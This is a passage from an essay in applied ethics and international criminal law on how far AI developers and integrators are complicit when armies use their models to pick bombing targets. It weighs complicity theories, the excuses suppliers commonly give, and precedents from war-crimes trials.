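Chiara Lepora, who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. In a short précis of their book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they first distinguish complicity from two things that people confuse with it. People who literally cooperate in a wrong are co-principals, and each is fully responsible for what they jointly do. Others are connected to a wrong but contribute nothing to it, such as someone who pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past. Complicity lies between these two and requires a secondary contribution, at least potentially causal, to a wrong that somebody else commits.

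On this account, an engineer who joins officers in planning the bombing of a refugee camp would be a co-principal. A company that knowingly supplies those officers with a model would be a complicit contributor. A technology executive who congratulates them afterwards contributes nothing to that attack, though the praise could contribute to a later one by encouraging it.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives two examples from computing. A researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm contributes to harm that others later do with it, but may deserve no blame. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. On that reading, an integrator that tailors its product to an unlawful purpose could be a co-principal rather than an accomplice.

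Lepora and Goodin use the idea of a "potentially causal" contribution to deal with superfluous help. A back-up assassin who never has to fire has still made a potentially essential contribution, because the first assassin could have missed. Gardner would find this harder to count as complicity.

The threshold for moral complicity is fairly low. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) gives three necessary conditions. The contribution must be neither involuntary nor accidental, the contributors must know that they are contributing, and they must know that what they are contributing to is wrong. Ignorance for which they are to blame counts as knowledge in both cases. They do not have to share the wrongdoer's purpose.

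Someone who passes this threshold is blameworthy *pro tanto*, which means that the blame is real but other considerations may outweigh it. An aid agency that gives food to a warlord, knowing that he will feed some of it to his soldiers, may be right to do so if civilians would otherwise starve. Lepora and Goodin would still say that the agency contributes to a wrong.

Lepora and Goodin hold that a contributor's pro tanto blameworthiness depends on four factors: how bad the principal wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for the contributory act, how much the act contributes to the wrong, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

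Some of these have parts. Responsibility depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily, and on both kinds of knowledge. Contribution depends on, among other things:

- centrality, or how much the wrong depended on the help;
- proximity, or how late in the chain of events the help came;
- reversibility, or how far the contributor could take it back.

The smuggler who gets a sniper's rifle past security makes a central contribution, but a less proximate one than the sniper who fires it.

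### Three suppliers to one strike

Suppose an air force deliberately bombs an apartment block that it knows is full of civilians. It found the building with a tool that ranks targets using intelligence summarised by commercial language models. Three companies helped. One developer had released an open-weight model to everyone, and the air force downloaded it. Another developer supplied a model under a military contract. An integrator built the tool's ranking function.

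We invented the scores in this table to see which conclusions depend on the numbers. Shared purpose runs from 0 to 10 and the other scores run from 0 to 1, with a single score for both kinds of knowledge. We combine them using the equation in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*: responsibility × badness × contribution, plus responsibility × shared purpose. Responsibility is voluntariness times knowledge, contribution is an unweighted average, and the badness of the strike is 10.

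| | Open-weight developer | Contract developer | Integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knowledge | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Centrality | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Proximity | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Irreversibility | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Contribution (average of the three rows above) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Shared purpose | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Blameworthiness** | **0.8** | **2.4** | **6.4** |

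The open-weight developer could foresee that some army would use its model, but knew nothing about this army. The contract developer knew its customer and had read reports of earlier unlawful strikes. The integrator's engineers had seen civilian buildings on the lists. The open-weight developer scores high on irreversibility because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas the contract developer can cut off access.

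The two developers have the same contribution score, for different reasons, so their overall scores differ only because of what they knew. The contract developer scores higher however centrality, proximity and irreversibility are weighted. Even if only irreversibility counted, the open-weight developer would score 1.8 and the contract developer 2.4. The integrator's rank above the contract developer is even more robust. The integrator scores at least as high in every row, so it is at least as blameworthy under any method of combining the scores in which more knowledge, contribution or shared purpose never reduces blame. A worse strike raises all three scores without changing their order.

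We can't rank suppliers by their place in the chain alone, because new facts about what they knew can change the ranking. If the integrator had every reason to think that the air force was ranking tanks, its knowledge score might fall to 0.2 and its total to 1.6, below the contract developer's. If the open-weight developer had released its model after learning that this air force was using an earlier version to find apartment blocks, its knowledge score might rise to 0.9 and its total to 3.6, above the contract developer's. A change of motive can matter as much. If the contract developer's executives wanted the residents dead, a shared-purpose score of 10 would raise its total to 8.4, above the integrator's.

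The example also shows a problem with multiplying by badness. Suppose badness is proportional to the number of people killed, and a cook who knowingly feeds an army makes a hundredth of a full contribution to its massacre of a thousand people. The cook would then be ten times as blameworthy as someone who makes a full contribution to a single murder by handing the killer the only available knife. This is hard to believe, even if the cook ought to have left. Lepora and Goodin's formula in words does not by itself imply this, because it leaves open how to combine the factors. For the same reason, it doesn't settle which of two suppliers is more blameworthy when one knew more and the other contributed more, so the theory is more useful for deciding what to ask about a supplier than for measuring its guilt.

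### A developer that does not share the aim

The theories differ on whether a developer is complicit when it knowingly helps but would prefer the military to behave lawfully. Suppose the contract developer's model did help the air force find the apartment block. The developer wants the revenue, and may want its country to win the war, but it does not want civilians killed.

Kadish's answer depends on how strictly we understand intention. The developer is not an accomplice if accomplices must act with the purpose of helping the crime, but it may be one under the standard of some courts, which accept knowledge instead. Gardner would say the developer made a causal contribution, since its model assisted. He would still ask what the developer knew and whether it had a justification, but his account of contribution doesn't require a shared aim. Lepora and Goodin would call the developer complicit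 because it knew what it was helping with, though less blameworthy than a company that wanted the deaths. Bazargan-Forward would reach much the same verdict without a theory of accomplices, by holding the developer directly responsible if it culpably risked causing an unlawful killing.

Kutz's answer is the hardest to predict because it depends on how we describe the joint project. If the project is "defending the country", the developer intends to take part, but defending the country isn't wrong. If it is "bombing apartment blocks", the developer will say that it never joined. The landmine engineer says something similar, and Kutz does not excuse him. A developer that keeps adapting its model for a targeting staff after learning what the staff does with it looks a lot like that engineer. The comparison doesn't fit a developer that posted its model on the internet and never dealt with the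 air force, and I think counting it as a participant would stretch the term.

Lepora and Goodin's verdict on the contract developer seems the most plausible. It explains why indifference is less bad than malice, but doesn't let a supplier escape blame by being indifferent to its customers' crimes. Kadish's worry about lawful business is serious, but it is mainly a reason to keep the criminal law narrow. Gardner's similar point about freedom matters a great deal in deciding how much of the morality of complicity to turn into law, but has little bearing on whether someone was complicit.

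### Complicity and negligence

A developer can also be at fault because its model doesn't work properly. This is a different wrong from complicity, and the two are easy to confuse when civilians have died.

Kutz describes a bank robbery in which a guard dies. The driver knowingly took part in a robbery, though he did not know it was a bank robbery. The gun dealer carelessly failed to check the customer's police record. We can add a second dealer, who sells guns that go off by accident. Those guns are just as dangerous in the hands of honest customers, so this dealer's fault has nothing to do with robbers.

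A developer whose transcription model invents violent sentences is like the dealer with the faulty guns. If the developer knew or should have known about the defect and sold the model for intelligence work without a warning, it was negligent or worse, even if every officer who used the model acted in good faith. Fixing the model would remove that fault, but not any complicity in deliberate attacks on civilians.

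A supplier's carelessness about its customers is harder to classify. Lepora and Goodin treat blameworthy ignorance as knowledge, so on their view a supplier that should have found out what an army was doing can be complicit. Kadish is much warier of this, at least in criminal law. In one Californian case he discusses, a man told his associates to get information from someone "at any cost", and one of them later shot that person dead. The court upheld the first man's conviction for first-degree murder because the killing was a foreseeable result of the assault he had encouraged. Kadish objects that such rules punish people for serious crimes when they were merely negligent.

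If the strike on the school in Minab was an honest mistake, the natural complaint against a software supplier is negligence, over the missing check for outdated intelligence. If those responsible acted recklessly, as the United Nations mission reportedly found, a supplier could also be complicit in their wrong. Kadish thinks liability for reckless help could be fair where the principal's own crime is one of recklessness. That might cover a supplier that knew staff were approving targets without checking them and kept helping them work faster. None of the reporting on Minab establishes that any supplier knew this.

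## Which excuses can a developer offer, and do they hold?

A company that has contributed to an unlawful killing can offer what philosophers call a justification, which denies that the act was wrong, or an excuse, which accepts that it was wrong but denies some of the blame. Companies that supply armed forces tend to mix the two. Arguing that the customer is fighting a just war is a justification, while pointing to the officer who approved the strike is mostly an excuse.

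### "Someone else would have supplied it"

In 2014 the Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, the British foreign secretary, called its origin "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought the gas from the United States. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, the philosopher James Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument, which holds that the sale leaves the victims no worse off than they would have been without it.

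AI developers have some evidence for a similar claim. Palantir says the Pentagon replaced Claude without any operational impact. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the report, weeks before Microsoft cut off any service, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead (Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*).

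Christensen distinguishes the claim that a sale made no difference from the claim that it was not expected to make one. Suppose a seller has strong evidence that nobody else offers the same weapons at the same price, sells them anyway, and later discovers that other suppliers did offer them. The sale made no difference, but the seller took a serious risk with other people's lives. For the same reason, Palantir's remark about Claude, made months after the Iran campaign began, can't show what Anthropic had reason to believe when it first agreed to supply the military.

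A seller who relies on the expected effect needs to know a lot. Christensen asks how much the customer wants and when, whether rivals can deliver in time, whether they might lose their export licences, and what they charge. A developer would also need to know whether a rival's model was already cleared for classified networks and how well it handled the relevant language. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) suggests replacing "someone else will" with "someone else might", because a substitute may take a long time to find or do the work less well. In a war, a month's delay could matter a great deal. Christensen's earlier article, *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, says that an extra seller can also drive down prices and leave the customer with more weapons.

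Suppose a rival would have delivered an equally good model on the same day. Christensen discusses a case from the philosopher Victor Tadros in which a soldier about to kill a villager offers Jim some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager dies either way, yet it is surely wrong for Jim to kill. The comparison with suppliers is imperfect, because Jim gets the jellybeans only if he kills, whereas an arms exporter gets paid even if rebels blow up the weapons on arrival. Christensen sketches a better reply to the excuse, that the seller exploits the victims by treating their vulnerability as a chance to profit. An undertaker also profits from death, but does so by helping the bereaved.

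Christensen's main reply is that victims suffer an additional harm when they reasonably believe the seller would have sold whatever the consequences for them. This harm is real, but it is small compared with being bombed, and victims may never learn whose model the army used.

The argument that someone else would do the work anyway would also excuse hired killers and gas-chamber attendants. Jonathan Glover's essay *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), a Polish translation of a 1975 paper in English, points out that somebody will always take those jobs. The argument is circular when there are only a few leading developers. OpenAI and Google could each cite the other, and an army would have two willing suppliers, neither of them responsible. One company's refusal might also influence the other, as Glover thinks a scientist's refusal to work on chemical weapons can influence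 colleagues.

If a developer has good evidence that a rival would have supplied a similar model, it can fairly say that withdrawing would have saved nobody. This weakens one reason to withdraw and perhaps reduces the blame, but the developer still supplied the model the army used.

### "It is a general-purpose tool"

Many developers would like to be in the position of an electricity company that powers an air base. The company sells the same current to a bakery, can't tell which part of the supply runs the targeting computers, and couldn't cut off the base without also cutting off its hospital. Few people would call it complicit in every strike. In interviews for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), several people from AI firms said that companies like theirs typically had no concerns about supplying the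 Pentagon, but they distinguished technology with both civilian and military uses from technology intended specifically for combat.

Research on responsibility for what other people do with a program after its release partly supports this. In *When AI Moves Downstream*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf compare a compiler, which turns programmers' code into instructions a machine can run, with a program that matches DNA samples. The compiler's developer has little responsibility for the programs that people compile with it. The developer of the DNA program does bear responsibility for how others use it, because the data are sensitive and the software has a special purpose.

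Grodzinsky and colleagues find that AI's generality supports limiting the developer's responsibility, while its riskiness, its training data and the developer's lack of control over future users count against limiting it. The lack of control makes more sense as a reason to take care before releasing a risky product that its maker can't control later. On its own it seems an odd reason to assign more responsibility, since a compiler's author has no control over users either. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that developers of large language models belong in the chain of responsibility, but their argument is mainly about bias in training data, so it gives limited guidance on war.

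Cloud storage falls somewhere between electricity and a targeting tool. Azure is a general-purpose product. But according to the Guardian investigation, Microsoft and Unit 8200 worked together on a plan to move large volumes of sensitive intelligence into it, after a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander. If that is right, Microsoft provided a service specific to the unit along with the general product. A company that helps a spy agency move its intercepts into cloud storage knows far more about how the storage will be used than one that only sells it online.

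At the other extreme, a function that ranks targets for one air force has no civilian use, and its makers can't call it general-purpose merely because it contains a general-purpose model. Christensen observes that people buy a novel or a pizza mainly for its effect on themselves, but buy weapons to affect others. Someone who sells weapons to an oppressive state should therefore presume that the weapons will do harm. That presumption seems reasonable for a targeting function but not for a spreadsheet.

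The defence that a model is a general-purpose product, like electricity, depends on what the company did for this customer as well as on how it trained the model. It is strong for a developer that sells everyone the same model and knows nothing in particular about the army. It weakens as the developer adapts the model to military data, tests it on targeting tasks or sends engineers to help. Unlike electricity, even an unmodified model can contribute to the content of a decision. It may write the summary of a building that an officer reads before approving a strike, and if that summary is wrong, the developer may have to explain why.

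### "Many people contributed, and an officer decided"

When many people contribute to a harm, each can blame the others. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Radeljić's *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), a severe critique of Israel's use of AI, argues that responsibility is now split among algorithm designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders, and that states exploit this to avoid accountability.

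Glover replies with an example in which 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. Every plate holds 100 beans, so the villagers again go hungry. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but it would be absurd to say that no bandit did any harm. Glover proposes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person who contributes is responsible for a fraction of it, here a hundredth, even if their own effect is too small to notice.

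Glover doesn't extend this to outcomes with a sharp threshold, such as an election, where one more vote for a candidate who is already winning changes nothing. A strike on a particular clinic is like the election, because it either happens or doesn't. The pace of a campaign is more like the beans, since a dozen programs may each save a few minutes per target. If the army uses the time saved for unlawful strikes, a developer can't escape responsibility just because nobody can trace any one strike to its program.

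Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of lecture notes on Glover, records a student's doubt that a tiny share of a harm is enough to make anyone's conduct wrong. That doubt is a fair defense of someone who once fixed a bug in a shared code library, but a much weaker one when three companies supplied the whole system.

Another person's decision to cause harm does not always excuse the developer. In an example from Grodzinsky and colleagues, a programmer writes software designed to take control of people's pacemakers without permission, and someone else uses it to assassinate people. The assassin chose freely, but the programmer is plainly culpable too. Grodzinsky and colleagues are more lenient towards a person who works on open-source machine-learning software that others later misuse. They borrow the idea of "vicarious responsibility" from the philosopher Trystan Goetze,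 who compares developers with parents. Parents may feel ashamed of what their child has done, and owe others an account of it, without being to blame. That seems about right for a developer far removed from a strike, provided it took care to anticipate misuse.

A developer might say that it supplied the model only because trained officers would check the results. This is a good defence if the developer had reason to expect checks by people with the time and information to disagree with the software. It is a weak defence if the developer advertised that its product would cut hours of vetting to minutes, or knew that officers were approving targets in seconds. The officer is usually more to blame than the developer, but both can be at fault.

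### "The army is defending people"

One person interviewed for the study of AI firms said that, if there is going to be war, "we'd prefer the United States to have the best armed forces." The speaker is claiming that supplying the army is right, and Christensen's earlier article gives that claim a philosophical basis. Everyone has a right to physical security, and states have a duty to protect it. States can't realistically do so without weapons, and those that can't make adequate weapons themselves must be able to buy them, so somebody must be permitted to sell them. If the right to security can justify selling missiles, it can certainly justify selling software that warns a city of incoming missiles.

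A developer could even have a duty to supply a warning system. If no other company can provide one that works, and people will die without it, refusing looks much like failing to rescue them. But the developer then can't also claim that someone else would have supplied it.

Christensen argues that the same right to security also limits the arms trade. A state that arms a regime which kills its own people or attacks its neighbours becomes complicit in that regime's crimes. The right also doesn't entitle people to as much security as possible. A mother in a safe neighbourhood has no duty to hire a guard to make her child slightly safer. This weakens the interviewee's argument, because wanting the "best" armed forces isn't the same as needing adequate ones. Even when there is a duty to protect people, it covers only permissible means. A mother may not kill a stranger to get a heart for her dying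 child, and similarly a supplier can't justify every contribution to a crime by pointing to the lives it saves elsewhere.

The difficult case is a mostly just campaign that includes crimes. Just war theory judges the decision to fight separately from the way an army fights, so a good cause doesn't excuse the shelling of a village. Christensen discusses support for rebel groups, which is permissible only if, among other conditions, the rebels can reasonably be expected not to attack civilians on purpose. Whether they meet this condition may change over time. A state can recall troops or jets it has sent, but not rifles. Christensen imagines future weapons that a supplier could disable remotely.

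A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it later, so it has to keep asking whether its original justification still applies. Lawfare, a national security publication, describes technology companies as having "kill switches" over state surveillance. Open-weight models can't be withdrawn after release, so their developers have to be more cautious at the start. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* raises a similar worry about inventors, since a rifle designed to repel an invader remains available for unjust wars long afterwards.

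Suppose an invaded country uses a company's model to predict missile attacks and to rank targets, and one of its brigades uses the rankings to shell villages. If the army stops the brigade and prosecutes its officers, the company has reason to ask questions but probably no duty to leave. If the shelling continues, the company should withdraw the ranking tool and keep the missile warnings running. The choice is much harder if the two functions can't be separated. Staying may then be right if the warnings save many lives and the company's part in the shelling is slight, but the company would still be contributing to a wrong.

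In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told staff that this would not affect the company's cybersecurity work for Israel. A spokesperson for the workers' group No Azure for Apartheid replied that "the vast majority" of the contract remained intact (SiliconANGLE (2025)). Whether Microsoft did enough depends on what the remaining services did and on how one judges Israel's military campaign in Gaza. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide there, which Israel denies. The commission is not a court, but if it is right, the crimes were not incidental to a mostly just war, and a supplier would have to withdraw everything that materially helped the military campaign.

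### "We can restrain them from the inside"

British ministers have long defended arms exports by arguing that if Britain didn't sell the weapons, less responsible countries would, with fewer restraints. *They say*, a guide from the Campaign Against Arms Trade, disputes this and denies that British weapons are easy to replace. An AI developer can make the ministers' argument too, and in one respect has a better case than an arms manufacturer, because it can change the product after the sale.

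A developer that justifies supplying the army by pointing to its influence over the army can't easily also claim that someone else would have supplied the model. If the army could easily replace the developer, the developer would have little leverage. The developer could argue that switching suppliers is possible but difficult enough for the army to accept some conditions, but it would need evidence of that difficulty.

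If a supplier says it keeps working with an army in order to restrain it, the best evidence would be a case where the army changed its plans after the supplier objected. The supplier would also need to show that it could find out how the army used its product, and that it had decided in advance what would make it leave. Without such a limit, it could cite its influence as a reason to stay indefinitely. Christensen doubts that arms are a good means of winning influence over an oppressive regime, since states have other incentives to offer. A seller also loses the chance to persuade other countries not to sell.

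The public record includes some restraint, but it is weak evidence for this defence. Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits on Claude cost it a $200 million contract, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. This shows that the company was willing to lose the contract to keep its limits, but not that the Pentagon gave up any surveillance or weapon because of them. Even the judge who ruled for Anthropic in August left the military free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A developer can keep its own model out of some uses, but that achieves less than restraining the military.

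Microsoft stopped providing services, but it learned what it needed to know largely from outside the company. Smith wrote that Microsoft had not looked at its customer's content, and thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. According to The New Arab, the company would not tell reporters how it would prevent the military from moving the surveillance work to another part of Microsoft's services. Palantir's new check for inconsistent intelligence is perhaps the best example of what a supplier can do by staying. But it came too late to prevent the Minab strike, and nobody has shown that it has stopped a bad strike since.

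### What engineers and executives owe

The people who work for a company can offer all of these defences for themselves. *Excuses, excuses* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2025) argues that AI developers, meaning the people who build the systems, are central to the business but marginal as moral agents. It says employers ask them to create "thinking machines" while allowing them not to think about their own roles, and it calls this morally unjustifiable. The article draws on Arthur Applbaum's work on adversary roles, such as a lawyer's, and on Alasdair MacIntyre's account of moral agency in the professions.

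Griffin and colleagues then compare the many-hands excuses with what developers told researchers in earlier studies. They find that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their assigned role. But developers lack a strong professional community that could scrutinise their choices, and many work in places that make it hard to act on their judgement. In Raith's *AI's moral architects*, a university interview, Griffin says that ethics takes practice and isn't just common sense. This explains why a lone engineer may struggle to object, but it is less of an excuse for an executive, who can set up a review process and protect the people who use it.

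Executives are usually more responsible than employees because they choose the customers, can demand information and can end a contract. But rank is an imperfect guide, because an engineer who works alongside targeting staff may know before any executive that civilian buildings are on the target lists. The engineer then has a duty to tell the executives.

An engineer who learns of a serious reason to think the company's product is contributing to unlawful attacks should at least object. Objecting is usually less risky than the alternatives, but it can still lead to dismissal. Microsoft fired five employees in connection with protests over its work for Israel (Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*). Objecting can also work, and pressure from employees and investors preceded Microsoft's decision to block the Israeli military from some Azure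 services, although the Guardian investigation was the direct cause.

A developer should refuse a task that would itself advance the wrong. An engineer who has seen apartment blocks on a target list should not improve the software that ranks the targets, even if a colleague will do it instead. But someone who trains the general model doesn't have to stop work just because one customer among thousands is an army.

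An engineer ought to resign when objections have failed and the job can't be done without contributing to serious wrongs. Glover considers a scientist who takes a chemical weapons job intending to work slowly, and warns that constant deceit is hard to confine to one part of a life. Such a scientist would also look hypocritical when criticising others for doing the same work. But Glover allows that a scientist with a large family, little influence and no other prospects might be right to take the job, and suspects that people who refuse any part in wrongdoing often leave others to suffer the consequences. An AI engineer with several other offers is in a very different position, as is an executive. An executive should try to cancel the military contract before resigning, because resigning quietly would leave it in force.

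## When is supplying a model a crime under international law?

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries only individuals. Its prosecutor could charge an executive or an engineer at an AI developer, but not the company itself. An ICC case over a military's use of AI would therefore depend on what particular people did, such as signing a contract or adapting a model, and on what each of them knew at the time. Some national courts can try companies, under different rules.

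A case against a model's supplier could fall under the Rome Statute, which binds the ICC, or under customary international law, the rules that states accept as binding even without a treaty. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone applied customary law. The two differ mainly on whether an accomplice must want to help the crime or need only know about it, which could decide the verdict for people who sell software for money.

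### A crime, and real help with it

Under the tribunals' case law, aiding and abetting has three elements. A principal must commit a crime, the accomplice's conduct must have a substantial effect on it, and the accomplice must have the required mental element.

To convict a supplier of aiding and abetting, prosecutors have to prove that somebody committed a crime, but they don't have to catch the person who committed it, or even name the officer who approved an unlawful strike. If an army buys a model for a massacre and then abandons the plan before attempting it, the seller has not aided and abetted that massacre.

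In the Blaškić case, the Yugoslav tribunal's appeal judges held in 2004 that prosecutors can establish a "substantial effect" without proving that the crime depended on the help. An executive therefore can't win an acquittal merely by proving that a rival's model would have done as well. Coco notes that the tribunals also didn't require the helper and the principal to have agreed on anything beforehand. It is less clear whether the ICC requires a substantial effect, though Coco cites scholars who argue that it should.

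Even so, this element is a serious obstacle to prosecuting anyone over a general-purpose model. Suppose headquarters staff used a language model to draft memos while a separate program picked the targets. The language model's effect on an unlawful strike would be slight, even if both programs ran on the same platform.

### Wanting the crime or knowing about it

Customary law uses the knowledge standard. In its 1999 judgment in the Tadić case, the Yugoslav tribunal said that accomplices must be aware of the essential elements of the principal's crime but need not share the principal's aim. Later judgments added that helpers need not know which crime the principal will commit, as long as they know that one of several crimes will probably be committed and one of them is in fact committed. The Special Court for Sierra Leone accepted awareness of a substantial likelihood that the help would assist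 a crime.

Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute is stricter. It covers a person who assists "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, including by providing the means to commit it. Even this standard does not require the helper to share all of the principal's intentions. In a genocide case, Coco explains, it is enough for the helper to be aware that the principal intends to destroy the group.

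Suppose an executive renews a contract after learning that an air force uses the company's model to find apartment blocks and bombs them to kill the residents. Under the knowledge standard, the executive has the mental element of an accomplice. Under the purpose standard, a defence lawyer can argue that the executive wanted only the fee and did not care whether the air force bombed anyone. This defence is weaker if the company is paid for each target found, because the executive has a reason to want more targets. People can also have two purposes at once, and someone who makes a crime easier in order to earn money may well intend both.

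Article 25(3)(d) may let prosecutors avoid the problem. It applies to anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. Coco thinks this could cover a technology supplier who provides or maintains an AI system for a client and is aware that the client means to use it to commit crimes.

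The ICC convicted the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga under this provision in 2014 for helping to arm the attackers of the village of Bogoro. Prosecutors had charged him as a principal, but the judges convicted him as an accessory. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, treat the case as a model for AI. They would hold programmers and procurement officers liable, along with commanders, for knowingly contributing to systems that carry a substantial risk of unlawful harm.

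Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute does not make a developer liable merely because it supplied a model to an army that it knew might misidentify buildings. Katanga knew that the fighters he helped meant to wipe out Bogoro's Hema civilians. A developer who sees a risk of misidentification does not thereby know that the army intends to kill civilians. The provision fits a supplier to a unit that bombs homes as a policy much better than a supplier to an army whose officers are sometimes careless.

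Which of these standards applies depends on the court. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the ICC, but Palestine joined in 2015, and the ICC claims jurisdiction over crimes committed in Gaza. An ICC prosecutor would have to apply Article 25.

### Help aimed at the crime: Perišić, Taylor and Šainović

The Tadić judgment also described an accomplice's acts as "specifically directed" to assist a particular crime. Judges attached little importance to the phrase for more than a decade, until the appeals chamber relied on it in February 2013 to acquit General Momčilo Perišić.

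Perišić was chief of staff of the Yugoslav army during the Bosnian war. He sent weapons, ammunition, fuel and officers to the Bosnian Serb army, which shelled civilians in Sarajevo and murdered thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica. A trial chamber sentenced him to 27 years for aiding and abetting. The appeal judges acquitted him because the Bosnian Serb army was also fighting lawful battles, and the evidence did not show that he had directed his aid at the crimes rather than at the general war effort. They considered proof of that direction especially important when the helper is far from the scene.

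Seven months later, the appeal judges of the Sierra Leone court rejected this requirement in the case of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, finding no specific-direction element in customary law. Taylor had supplied arms, ammunition and other support to rebels who murdered, raped and mutilated civilians in Sierra Leone. The judges upheld his 50-year sentence. They did not need to trace a particular bullet to a particular victim, because they could consider the effect of his support on the rebels' whole campaign of crimes. This matters for AI because public evidence is much stronger for a model's use in a campaign than for its use in a particular strike.

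The Yugoslav tribunal's appeal judges abandoned the Perišić test of specific direction in January 2014. They did so in the Šainović case, when considering the liability of co-defendant Vladimir Lazarević, a general whose troops took part in expelling Kosovo Albanians. In 2015 the tribunal ordered a retrial of two Serbian security officials whom a trial chamber had acquitted partly for lack of specific direction. The dispute seems largely over in customary law, but the ICC is not bound by these rulings and must interpret its own statute's wording on purpose.

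The Perišić test matters most for goods with lawful uses. A company that sells a general-purpose model to an army has much the same defence as Perišić, that it helped a war effort in which some soldiers committed crimes. Under the test, that defence would usually succeed. Without the test, judges must separate innocent suppliers from guilty ones by asking what they knew and how much they helped.

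The Šainović ruling looks better than one requiring specific direction, because that test protects too many people. Under it, a supplier who knew all about a series of massacres could keep sending the weapons used in them, provided the customer also used the same weapons in ordinary battles. Defenders of the test reasonably fear that, without it, reading about a single crime would be enough to make a supplier guilty. Almost every army commits some crimes in a long war, so nobody could then safely supply an ally. Judges can prevent this by requiring real knowledge and a substantial effect.

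### Suppliers who have stood trial

Since its beginnings, international criminal law has dealt with people who sold useful goods to murderers. In March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a firm that supplied Zyklon B. The gas killed lice in barracks and clothing, but the SS also used it to murder people at Auschwitz. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, the United Nations War Crimes Commission's report of the trial, the firm was the exclusive agent for the gas east of the Elbe. It took the orders, but the gas went directly from the manufacturer to the camps.

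Bruno Tesch, the owner, denied knowing that anyone used the gas on people. His lawyer argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses was not a war crime. A former bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report in which Tesch proposed killing Jews with the gas and offered to train SS men to do it. The prosecution also cited deliveries to Auschwitz, which reached nearly two tons a month in early 1944. The defence replied that killing even a million people took so little gas, compared with killing insects, that nobody would have noticed the difference. Sales figures alone are equally ambiguous evidence of what an AI supplier knew, as with the Israeli military's 200-fold increase in its use of commercial models.

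The judge advocate, who advised the court on law, told its members they had to be sure of three facts: that Zyklon B had killed Allied nationals, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for. No witness or document directly showed that Karl Weinbacher, Tesch's deputy, knew. But he ran the firm for some 200 days a year, and all incoming orders went through him, as Tesch said in a statement published by The National Archives. The court convicted both men, and they were hanged. Their lawyers had argued in mitigation that the SS would have got what it wanted without Tesch, and would have handed Weinbacher to the Gestapo if he had refused.

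The third man, Joachim Drosihn, was the firm's senior gassing technician. The judge advocate said that if Drosihn could not have influenced or prevented the deliveries to Auschwitz, he could not be guilty, even if he knew how the SS used the gas. The court acquitted him. Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Tesch & Stabenow Case* (2017), a German exhibition text, says that he later returned to the firm as a partner.

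Drosihn's acquittal should reassure an engineer who trains a general model and merely hears that an army is misusing it, but it offers less reassurance to one who adapts the model for that army. Drosihn was charged with supplying gas, and he did not control the supply. The exhibition text says that he gave courses to the SS, though he denied this at trial. If he had knowingly taught them to kill people with the gas, the teaching would itself have been a contribution, regardless of who handled the gas sales. An engineer's work on a targeting tool can count as a contribution in the same way.

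The industrialist Friedrich Flick gave money rather than goods. He belonged to a circle of about forty businessmen, officials and SS officers around Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. *The Flick Trial*, another War Crimes Commission report, says members gave Himmler more than a million Reichsmarks a year, including 100,000 from one of Flick's companies. Flick said he thought the money paid for Himmler's cultural hobbies. Prosecutors could not prove that any of it directly funded crimes, but the payments continued after the crimes of the SS must have been common knowledge.

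An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Flick in December 1947. Its judgment, reproduced in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal Volume VI*, says he gave Himmler "a blank check". Some of the money must have helped maintain the SS, and the judges thought it immaterial whether it paid for salaries or lethal gas. They also rejected the argument that international law binds only officials. Flick received seven years for this and other crimes, according to nuremberg.media's *Reichs Servants Before the Trial* (2021).

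One of those crimes was using forced labour. Several of Flick's co-defendants escaped conviction on that charge because refusing the workers would have exposed them to severe punishment. The judges denied Flick this defence because he had approved a manager's efforts to win a bigger production quota, for which the manager obtained Russian prisoners of war. They would not excuse businessmen who had sought more work from the regime.

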